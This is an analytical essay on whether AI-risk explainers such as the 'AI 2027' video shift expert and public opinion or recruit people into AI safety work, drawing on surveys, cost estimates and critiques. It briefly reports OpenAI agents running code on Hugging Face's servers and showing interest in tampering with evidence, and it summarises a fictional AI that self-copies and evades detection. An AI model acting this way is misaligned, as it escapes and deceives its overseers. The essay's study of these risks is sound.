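Employees of AI companies give similar reasons. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, even though she kept updating her predictions. Dawn Song cited her own tests showing that AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

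These reasons make sense because beliefs about speed and danger are closely connected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought AI was about five times as likely to cause a global catastrophe if it progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Even the optimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Researchers who learn that AI is more advanced than they expected therefore have a reason to worry more, whether or not they have seen an explainer.

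But progress can't be the whole explanation. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the same kind of AI, and all three have watched it improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the risk as 10–20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%. A capable chatbot frightens only people who also accept an argument about where it leads, and LeCun knows that argument well but isn't convinced. Bengio already knew of the danger when ChatGPT arrived, so earlier explainers and conversations may have helped him recognise what it could mean, even though they had not changed his mind on their own.

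Researchers also influence one another. In the forecasting project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, though people may also want to fit in. John Schulman, who had written one of the texts in Gates and Burns's pilot, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A list of 1,171 colleagues probably impressed many researchers more than a well-made video by a stranger would.

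The effect of incidents is the hardest to separate from other influences. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an incident that had triggered many of the concerns researchers expressed in September 2026. That month, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Neither was newly persuaded of the risk, since Hubinger had worked on alignment for years and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's earlier estimate as 46%. Christiano seems to have changed his view of how soon a loss of control could happen.

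Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". "Internalizes" may describe what happened to many researchers better than "learned" would, because they knew the argument long before they began to take it seriously.

Others who seemed to change their minds in September 2026 may have held the same views all along and kept quiet. In the resignation thread quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote that he had heard senior researchers express fear in private, and that they often sound more measured in the press. Several others at AI companies spoke up after him.

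All these accounts rely on memory, which is fallible. People may prefer to credit evidence they saw at work rather than a YouTube video, even if the video influenced them. Journalists also seek out researchers who changed their minds, and have less reason to interview the thousands who watched the same progress and felt much the same as before. Surveys are a better way to learn about those researchers.

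### Has the field become more worried?

The largest regular survey doesn't show an obvious shift in researchers' views after ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. On its question about extinction or severe disempowerment, which Kestin and Soares adapted for their own work, the median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

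The median had also been 5% in the 2022 survey, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. Researchers clearly noticed the progress, but the typical researcher did not become more worried about extinction, which is quite different from what Hinton and Bengio describe. Perhaps faster progress worried only researchers who already found the argument plausible. The median may also be too crude to reveal a small change, because many unsure respondents choose a round number like 5%.

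An average three times the median means a minority gave very high answers. A persuasive explainer could double that minority without changing the median, so both numbers are worth following.

AI has changed a lot since 2023, but newer figures are scarce. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, though in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and still used the researchers' 2023 answers for comparison.

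Other recent studies asked different questions:

- University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked what worried them most. The answer was generally not existential risk, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*
- In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive progress.
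- In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

The questions are too different for this sequence to show growing alarm. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, name misinformation as their biggest worry and want development to slow down, all at the same time. The London survey measured salience, the November survey measured a policy preference, and the 25 interviews were with a small group of leading researchers. The November result suggests that many researchers support the kind of slowdown that campaigners want, but it doesn't show how many would have supported one in 2023, or whether they want it because of the risk of extinction.

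Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the "AI-doomer" perspective. Around 14% of the about 20,000 people invited took part. Grace and colleagues took steps to measure and reduce this kind of bias, but if sceptics became more likely to refuse from one survey to the next, the average risk estimate would rise without anybody changing their mind.

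A clear rise in a future survey wouldn't show that explainers had worked, since researchers have also seen new models, the OpenAI incident and their colleagues' resignations. The field itself is changing too. Suppose that 1,000 researchers give an average estimate of 10%, and 100 newcomers with an average of 40% then join them. The new average is nearly 13%, although none of the original researchers has moved:

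$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10 + 100 \times 40}{1{,}100} \approx 12.7$$

Explainers could have caused that rise by persuading students to enter the field, even if they had no effect on anyone already in it.

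## Do explainers bring people into AI safety work?

MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, estimated in 2024 that the field had about 500 technical researchers. Ten more would have been a 2% increase. A video could therefore be worth making even if it didn't change public opinion, provided a handful of viewers went on to spend their careers on AI safety.

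Asya Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), she argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field for life almost doubles their own lifetime contribution, perhaps with very little effort. She counts Robert Miles's videos among the content that has influenced careers, but warns that most people who make content shouldn't expect it to reach many others.

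Students are the natural audience for explainers, since established researchers already have views about AI and seem hard to persuade with a text or video. In a 2020 survey by Open Phil (now Coefficient Giving), the median respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas at age 20.

### What creators hear from their viewers

The best-known evidence is Abramovitch's informal poll of about 50 people, in which everyone named Miles first and three credited his videos with their work in AI safety. Abramovitch and Chen word this more carefully, saying the three credited the videos "at least partially". Abramovitch sometimes asked people for their favourite AI safety creator and sometimes asked which AI safety YouTubers they watched. The answers show which channels people can name, but not how they got their jobs. He also didn't report how many of the 50 worked in the field, beyond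 four whom he had messaged directly, so the three could be a modest share of 40 safety researchers or a remarkable share of ten.

Other creators have similar stories. Michaël Trazzi says he has met quite a few people at MATS and at AI safety organisations who discovered the subject through his podcast. They probably did, but he is unlikely to hear from listeners it didn't influence.

A survey from early 2021 gives a better idea of scale. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, asked anyone interested in AI safety what they needed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organiser later guessed from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. At least 120 people answered one of the questions, so Miles may well have sent 60 or more who were interested enough to fill in a form about their careers.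 By her recollection, somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. A link to that help under the video might have been more useful to them than another argument.

A later test was less encouraging. Miles mentioned MATS on his YouTube and TikTok channels while it was recruiting for summer 2023. MATS had expected the publicity to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but shortly before applications closed it had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. The test was demanding because MATS looks for people with postgraduate research experience and sets them difficult tasks. It also couldn't detect people who might apply years later, such as a teenager who watches Miles for years and then hears about MATS from somebody at university.

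### How people say they entered the field

Larger surveys have asked people how they got involved, though mostly in effective altruism or in work on global catastrophic risks rather than in AI safety alone. In its 2020 survey, Open Phil asked 217 people to "tell us about how you first learned about" the ideas, and a staff member sorted the answers by hand. In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly asks members of the effective altruism community where they first heard of it and has them choose from a list.

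| Survey | Most common answer | Videos and podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Phil, 2020 | Personal contact, about 26% | Podcasts, about 2% |
| Open Phil, 2023 | University groups, 25% | No video channel among the common answers |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Personal contact, 17.9% | Videos other than TED talks, 2% of men and 0.4% of women |

The published list from 2023 goes down to influences that only five people named, so Miles was probably not a common answer.

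These surveys can detect a broadcast that recruits many people. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 15.2% of people who got involved in effective altruism that year first heard of it from a podcast. Across all years, about 60% of those who chose podcasts had heard about it on Sam Harris's show. Harris already had a large audience when he took up the subject. If videos had been recruiting on that scale by 2024, they would probably have shown up in the surveys too.

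Still, the low figures for video do not settle the question. Bergal thinks people now often enter AI safety without passing through effective altruism, and a survey of that community would not include somebody who went from YouTube to a machine-learning lab. The three surveys also predate AI in Context. Entry routes can change quickly. The forum LessWrong was the first source for 39% of the community survey's respondents in 2014 and for fewer than 10% a decade later.

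Training programmes could supply more relevant figures. BlueDot Impact's course page *Technical AI Safety* says the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well, but it does not break down how they found the course.

### Who gets the credit

These surveys all mostly reach people who stayed in the field. They are unlikely to reach someone who watched Miles, took a course and then went to work for a bank, or a student who was put off the subject by a gloomy video. MATS had the same problem when it asked former participants how low a stipend they would have accepted. As it pointed out, people who found the stipend too low had never become participants.

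Older channels have an advantage because careers take time to develop. At least half of Open Phil's 2020 respondents had encountered the ideas by 2015, a decade before AI in Context launched. Open Phil estimated that respondents typically came to its advisers' attention two to four years after that first encounter. On that schedule, the *AI 2027* video of July 2025 would produce most of its recruits between 2027 and 2029. Miles also had little competition for years, so a student who found AI safety on YouTube in 2018 would probably have found him, regardless of how good his videos were.

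Most people also have several influences. The researcher Neel Nanda, whose account Bergal quotes, read a Harry Potter fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky at 14 and went to a summer programme three or four years later. He then joined an effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. He still nearly took a job in finance, but instead did three AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic. At least five organisations or authors could count him as a success. They might all be right, if he would have gone into finance had any one of them been missing, but adding up their claims would count the same researcher five times. Even Aric Floyd, who presents the AI in Context videos, mainly credits personal invitations and a workshop for his involvement.

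80,000 Hours found the same overlap in its 2022 user survey. Of its respondents, 61% called 80,000 Hours the most important influence on their careers, while 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation, had also influenced them. Respondents could easily fail to mention a video that made them curious enough to join a university group, because people tend to remember the friends they made there instead.

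How people find a survey can also affect which sources get credit. In 2024, 15.8% of Rethink Priorities' respondents had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. The figure was 11.5% without the people 80,000 Hours had sent to the survey. Similarly, Miles's share of the AI Safety Support survey was large because his audience heard about the survey from him and answered it.

Finally, some people would have entered the field without an explainer. MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would most likely have been doing that winter if it didn't exist. Twenty-four percent said alignment research on their own, and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. A person who clicks on a technical video about alignment may be just as close to joining the field. The *AI 2027* video had a much broader audience, so a smaller share of its viewers would have found the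 field without it, but a smaller share were likely to join.

### How many recruits would pay for a video?

Nobody knows how many careers the *AI 2027* video changed, but with two assumptions about a training programme, we can work out how many it would need to have changed to match that programme.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the video | $160,000 | Makers' estimate, including an assumed value for staff time |
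| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | Makers' figure |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | Makers' figure |
| Cost of training one person | $40,000 | Assumed |
| Share of trainees who enter the field only because of the training | 40% | Assumed |

The $40,000 is meant to cover a stipend, housing, an office and staff. MATS paid $4,800 a month in stipends alone. The 40% is a rough guess from two MATS surveys. In one, 78% of the former participants who replied were working on alignment. In the other, up to 37% of a single cohort would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives about 40%, although the surveys covered different groups of people.

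With these numbers, the programme pays $100,000 for each extra career, and the video breaks even at 1.6:

$$\frac{\$40{,}000}{0.40} = \$100{,}000 \qquad \frac{\$160{,}000}{\$100{,}000} = 1.6$$

That is one career for every 5.6 million views, or for every 123,000 new subscribers. If the programme could produce an extra career for $25,000, the video would need to produce 6.4 to match it, which is still only one for every 1.4 million views.

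A viewer who decides to work on AI safety usually needs training too. Suppose that each of the video's *n* recruits also takes a $40,000 training place, and that all of them stay in the field (both assumed). The video then matches the programme when:

$$\frac{160{,}000}{n} + 40{,}000 = 100{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 2.7$$

Three recruits would be enough, and a video with 8.9 million views plausibly found three. It is less clear whether they would add anything to the field. MATS accepted only 63 of 429 applicants that winter because it was short of money and mentors' time, and it considered even the people it narrowly rejected to be generally quite talented. If a viewer takes one of those places, somebody else loses it, so the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. The video would be worth much more if its recruits started new organisations or had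 skills that the existing applicants lacked.

The threshold is also low because the chosen example was an unusually popular video. If it had drawn 50,000 views, the top of the team's forecast, it would have needed to produce one career for every 31,000 views, nearly 180 times the rate required with its actual views. The Grok video, which cost $174,000, needs to produce about 1.7 careers from 2.7 million views.

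Abramovitch and Chen estimate that Miles's channel cost $1 million over ten years, so at $100,000 per career, it would need to have brought roughly ten people into AI safety. Among about 50 people in one city, three gave him at least some credit for their careers. He has probably inspired more than ten people worldwide, though some of them would have found the field without him.

New recruits may also have less time to contribute than earlier ones did. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who started studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would therefore already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment, where most explainers operate. Another replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research. If the first commenter is right, a first-year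 student inspired by a video may be starting too late to become a useful researcher, but might still work on policy.

### How a channel could count its recruits

The AI in Context team has no good data on its viewers or their behaviour. When a commenter asked what the team was aiming for, Chana Messinger replied that "we don't know how much impact we're having" and called this the team's biggest open question. The team wants viewers to act on what they have learned, but isn't sure what they should do. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports how many views the Grok video received, but not how many careers it influenced.

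The same update does report career outcomes for the charity's job board. The charity surveyed 91 organisations and learned of around 181 new placements that it could attribute to the board. Employers can provide this information because they know where an applicant saw the advertisement. They have no reason to know which video the applicant watched years earlier, so a channel would have to ask the applicants.

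BlueDot, MATS and the 80,000 Hours advising service could all use their application forms to ask the same two questions, where people first heard about AI safety and what has influenced them since. The answer options for both would include several video channels by name, in random order, alongside books, friends and university groups. Asking everyone who applies would include people who are later rejected or drop out, and contacting them again after two years would show who stayed. The organizations could also borrow the MATS question and ask what applicants would be doing if they had never seen the video, though many people will find that hard to answer.

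Course enrolments would give a channel an earlier signal than career changes. BlueDot's "hundreds" out of more than 10,000 people could mean anything from about 2% to 9%. Assuming that 3% of course participants enter the field because of the course, 1.6 careers correspond to about 53 extra participants. With a separate link under each video, the channel could count viewers who sign up straight away, but not those who come back a year later through a search engine.

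Links and forms can't show who would have signed up anyway. To find out, a channel could pay YouTube to advertise its video in a random half of 40 university cities, then compare course applications from the two halves. If the cities normally produce 1,000 applications, about 500 from each half, chance alone could easily create a gap of 60. The advertising would then have to raise applications by at least 12% to be noticeable. Cities also differ in size and in how many students study computer science, which would make the comparison noisier unless the researchers paired similar cities first. The result would apply to people who saw an advertisement, who are probably less interested than viewers who found the video themselves.

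## What is lost when the argument is simplified?

The *AI 2027* scenario came with five research appendices, and almost nobody would watch a video that went through them all. Explainers have to leave things out. Critics mostly object to four ways of doing it:

- presenting an uncertain forecast as though it were settled
- keeping the conclusion but dropping the reasons for it
- making experts sound more united than they are
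- using pictures or words that suggest the wrong danger, such as robots, malice or a machine that has become conscious

The 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027* is a good case study because the original forecast, the script and many of the complaints are public.

### From "a substantial chance" to a date

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a superhuman coder, an AI that is clearly better at programming than the best human engineers. In the story, an AI company finishes one in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of it to speed up its research.

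The scenario's authors, who work at a forecasting nonprofit, were much less sure than this sounds. One of the appendices, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), gives "a substantial chance" of a superhuman coder by 2027 if no war, pandemic, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem gets in the way. In May 2025 one of the authors, Eli Lifland, lowered his own probability after feedback.

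In the video *We're not ready for superintelligence*, which came out two months later, Floyd (2025) tells viewers, "March 2027: Agent-3 is ready." Agent-3 is the fictional coder. The table shows how the forecast moved from the appendix to the public.

| Where | How the forecast appears |
|---|---|
| Appendix | "A substantial chance" of a superhuman coder by 2027, if nothing major interferes |
| Video | The superhuman coder "is ready" in March 2027 |
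| A comment on the video's launch post | By 2027 "we're all gonna die" |
| A headline in *Inc.* | An expert had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027 |

The last two rows replace a programming milestone with the end of the world, which comes several years later in the scenario. The video isn't clearly to blame for either. The commenter liked the video and was giving an example of how such stories can sensationalise, and the headline writer may never have seen it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticises *Inc.* and other outlets for implying a confidence about 2027 that the authors never had.

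The title of the AI 2027 scenario can make 2027 look like the forecasters' median date. One reader in *Comments on AI 2027* finds the title odd because the forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The reader worried that 2027 would pass quietly and discredit the warning just before people needed it. According to a reply, every author considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year and gave it at least a 20% chance.

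A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive and still think it will probably arrive later. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. No other year is more likely than 2027, but there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without a superhuman coder. Viewers who hear only "March 2027" can't know how likely a later date is.

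The video does include caveats. Floyd says it is very unlikely that events will unfold exactly as the authors describe, and that the scenario is "not prophecy". But he says so only after both endings, about three quarters of the way through. The average view covered 29% of the video, so even if everyone else had left in the first second, the share of views that reached the caveats could not have been higher than:

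$$\frac{29\%}{75\%} \approx 39\%$$

Everyone who watched the video's opening heard that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, is known for being "very early and very right" about AI. The evidence for this is his earlier forecast of the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blogger who helped write the new scenario also praises that forecast, but says it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period, and the video leaves out the "somewhat garbled" qualification.

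The authors are also more confident in some parts of their story than in others. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, April 2027 is the last point in the scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The secret deal between American and Chinese AI systems and human extinction both come later. The video calls that ending the authors' best guess, but otherwise narrates it in the same confident present tense as the earlier events.

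### How much of the forecast is judgement?

A commenter on 80,000 Hours' review of its first two videos listed three missing caveats: the forecast depends on its authors' intuitions; critics say the model's design largely determines the result, whatever the data; and much of the data comes from a disputed METR graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

An invented example shows how a model can settle its own answer. Suppose that the length of task AI can handle takes six months to double, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings become so fast that infinitely many of them fit into five years:

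$$6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + \dots = \frac{6}{1 - 0.9} = 60 \text{ months}$$

Task length becomes infinite in five years whether AI can manage one-minute or one-hour tasks today. If every doubling took six months instead, the length would keep growing but never become infinite. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the starting measurement. The AI Futures Project published an analysis of how much this kind of accelerating growth affected its model. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a more technical audience, has a section called "When do time horizons go infinite?" The video doesn't explain the issue.

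The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* uses *AI 2027* as its main example of ad hoc modelling and quotes a local saying that a skilled Excel user can justify any decision.

Other numbers are openly guesses. In a podcast with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo explained how the authors estimated the speed at which superintelligent AI could build a robot economy. They started with how fast American car factories switched to making aircraft during the Second World War. He then reasoned that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. The authors settled on perhaps five times wartime speed. This is a reasonable way to get a rough number, but someone else could just as reasonably have picked two or ten.

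The podcast episode played the video's whole soundtrack, followed by an interview that explained some of the reasoning. YouTube viewers got the video with a list of links instead of the interview.

The commenter goes too far in saying that people who don't share or trust the authors' intuitions have no particular reason to take the conclusions seriously. Forecasters with good records deserve some weight even when they can't fully justify their numbers, and Lifland ranks first on a large forecasting platform's all-time leaderboard. But the video didn't tell viewers that they were relying on the forecasters' judgement, so they couldn't decide how much weight to give it. In its review, the team mentions "too speculative" as a common complaint from viewers but doesn't discuss whether the complaint was justified.

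### What has happened since

Some complaints were about AI itself. Viewers called language models mere "prediction tools" that could never reach superintelligence, and critics of METR's graph thought it was useless for predicting what future systems could do. These objections look weaker in December 2026 than when the video came out, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

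In the scenario, a safety team worries in January 2027 that its AI could hack into other servers, copy itself and evade detection. In the real attack, OpenAI's agents got their code running on Hugging Face's servers, and one in five showed interest in tampering with evidence, according to the campaign page *Do not accept*. The worry no longer sounds far-fetched, although the real agents did not do everything the fictional team feared.

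The authors have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. The table gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
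| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

They then moved back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brings Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the authors' dates had moved slightly earlier again by August.

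The scenario's date for the superhuman coder is still three months away, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. Even if it turns out to be nearly right, the criticism about missing caveats would stand. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than two years within nine months of publication, about what one would expect from an honest forecaster who is very unsure. A viewer in July 2025 would have benefited from knowing how unsure he was.

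### Does the video make an argument?

Matt Reardon wrote a critique of the video, objecting mostly that it makes no argument. The team linked to the critique in its review and noted that he thought the Grok video did better, but it did not reply point by point there. It had earlier defended storytelling on the grounds that newcomers will follow a story before they trust the teller, which partly answers his objection. The team later adapted a book-length argument for its third video.

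The transcript published by 80,000 Hours suggests that Reardon is mostly right, though "no argument" is a little harsh. About halfway through, the video stops the story to give an easy-to-follow argument for how an AI could end up with the wrong goals. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, much as people train animals, and can't directly inspect what goals the systems have learned. A system that behaves well may be like a job applicant who claims to love the company but just wants to be paid.

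The video leaves out the next step in the usual argument, which is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources. It says instead that training gave Agent-4, the coder's successor, a deep drive to accumulate knowledge and resources. This turns a conclusion of the argument into a fact about one character, so a viewer could accept the whole story and still think the solution is simply not to train an AI to be greedy.

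The video also doesn't explain why a superintelligence would remove humanity entirely rather than push it aside. Floyd compares human extinction to people killing off chimpanzees to build the city of Kinshasa. But chimpanzees still exist elsewhere, so the comparison supports the claim that humans would lose control better than the claim that they would go extinct.

### Experts who seem to agree

After the story, the video plays clips of people who dispute parts of it. One says the better ending, in which researchers solve alignment after a short delay, is a fantasy. Another says people have been wrongly announcing AGI for 12 to 15 years. Floyd then tells viewers that none of these experts doubts that a wild future is coming, and that they disagree only about whether it will arrive before today's kindergartners finish college.

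That may be a fair summary of the clips, but the makers chose them. It also reduces the disagreement to one about timing, when experts such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are also far apart on the risk itself.

The commenter who listed the missing caveats also said the video insinuates that most experts accept its main assumptions. The commenter's best evidence was a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale up to AGI. That result conflicts with Floyd's remark that there seems to be no grand discovery left to make. It conflicts less with the scenario, because Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find new approaches on the way to superintelligence.

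Signatories of the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but campaigns have presented this as a stronger claim. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* has a headline saying that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction could sign the statement without thinking the two risks are equal, since 1% is plenty to justify making it a priority.

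*Do not accept* goes further by citing the statement as support for its claim that AI "will very likely kill everyone", but the statement gives no probability. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

### Robots, malice and consciousness

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars thought the public mostly hears extremes. In the hopeful stories, AI solves every problem or works like magic, and in the frightening ones it takes over the world or takes people's jobs. The scholars wanted more stories about what AI actually does in everyday life. Chubb and colleagues add that the media keep showing "scary robots" and that eerie film music strengthens the impression of a machine uprising.

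This is evidence of what scholars think the public believes, because the researchers didn't ask the public. The earlier experiment also gives some reason for caution, since menacing film pictures had no effect on support for AI. But that experiment measured whether people wanted AI developed, not what they thought might go wrong. A picture of a robot could leave support unchanged and still convince people that a company is safe as long as it doesn't build robots.

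The *AI 2027* video handles this problem well. Floyd says that when he talks about what an AI wants, he doesn't mean that it is conscious. He compares it to the Volkswagen Group, which he thinks wants less regulation even though it isn't alive. At the end of the story, the AI kills people out of indifference rather than hatred. Each point takes a few seconds and prevents a common misunderstanding.

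### MIRI's advertisement

"Do not accept", the campaign MIRI launched in November 2026, leaves much less time for the argument than a 35-minute video. rcc, who criticised the campaign on LessWrong, points out that neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. Viewers might confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", the name Donald Trump has been using for AI in general.

The main complaint is about the film's emotional appeal. An effective appeal makes people feel bad about something and then asks them to stop it. According to rcc, the film makes people feel bad about human extinction, which hardly anyone favours, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without explaining why it would lead to extinction. The reasons are on the website, but rcc doubts that many people will go there to find out why "the scientists are trying to kill you".

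Caleb Biddulph, another user, replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone. This may well be true, but it's an awkward defence. Viewers who fill in the argument from *The Terminator* will imagine an army of hostile robots, and the campaign will have misled them even though its preview image, a close-up of a girl's eye, shows no robots.

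Seth Herd made a better case. He thinks almost any advertising is better than none, because people may take silence to mean that hardly anyone cares. He also thinks the public knows enough to supply what an advertisement leaves out, since the attack on Hugging Face was in the news. An advertisement can remind people of an argument they have heard elsewhere, but how well this works depends on how many have heard it. Most participants in Engagious' focus groups that August had never heard of the attack.

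MIRI is deliberately blunt. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the organisation accepts that some people may discount it or stop inviting it, and considers this worthwhile to gain a reputation for straight talk and a "clear and uncomplicated agenda". But a campaign can state its conclusion bluntly and still give a reason for it.

### When a text is too easy

Making a subject easy to follow may have a drawback even when every sentence is accurate. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which laypeople read real science articles written for either the public or experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

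Some simplification is sensible, since people have little reason to agree with an article they can't follow. But an easy text may make a hard question look easy, so that readers underestimate how much they still depend on experts. The rise in confidence among newcomers at the Harvard talk could be an example, although they may simply have learned something.

People also overrate how well they understand ordinary things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. Video may make this worse. In *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), Kardas and O'Brien found that people who repeatedly watched someone perform a skill, such as throwing darts, became more confident that they could do it but performed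 no better.

None of these experiments was about AI, and following an argument is not much like throwing darts. But video makers could run a similar test cheaply. They could ask viewers to rate how well they understand why AI might be dangerous, have them explain in a few sentences why a system with a harmless goal would resist being switched off, and then ask them to rate their understanding again. If the ratings fell sharply, the video would have made viewers feel they understood the argument without teaching them much of it.

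The easiness effect applies to both sides of the debate. A breezy clip that dismisses language models as autocomplete probably makes viewers as overconfident as one that warns of extinction.

### Dread and fatalism

The commenter who worried that the *AI 2027* video would leave young viewers feeling powerless had also felt some dread, and pointed out that many students in the audience would graduate after 2027. Another commenter had been avoiding *AI 2027* to protect their mental health, but Floyd's manner helped them get through the video. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former teacher says apathy is the main enemy in their new job, including the habit of telling ourselves that nothing can be done.

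These are anecdotes, and the better evidence is about other subjects. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 45% said their feelings about climate change were harming their daily lives, and 56% thought humanity was doomed. The survey can't show how much of this came from frightening messages and how much from floods and heatwaves.

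Experiments on whether fear leads people to give up have mixed results. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages generally worked. They worked better when they also told people what to do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. But most of the studies were about matters such as health, where individuals can protect themselves in ways they can't against superintelligence.

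Climate change is a closer comparison. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased information sharing on social media the most, by about 12%, but they reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting. If AI explainers have the same effect, a frightening video could spread widely while making its viewers less likely to do anything difficult.

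A wrong date could add to the harm. Someone who believes the world will end in 2027 has little reason to finish a degree, or to begin a career in AI safety that would take four years to produce results. Floyd does offer viewers an alternative to enthusiasm and dismissal, which is to "stress out about it a lot" and perhaps try to help.

### What a short version can keep

Most viewers of the *AI 2027* video were never going to read the appendices. About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and many of them presumably read only part of it. The video drew several times as many views. For most of its audience, the realistic alternative was no account of the scenario at all, or a headline like the one in *Inc.*

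A short version can also preserve an argument. MIRI's *Take Action* says that people don't need years of technical experience to see why rushing to build far smarter machines is a bad idea. It compares AI to a bridge. If an engineer is very unsure whether a bridge will collapse, nobody should drive over it. The comparison leaves out all the computer science but keeps the main inference, that uncertainty is itself a reason to wait. It also lets critics see which claims to dispute. They can reply that the risk is much smaller than the one on the bridge, or that waiting has drawbacks of its own.

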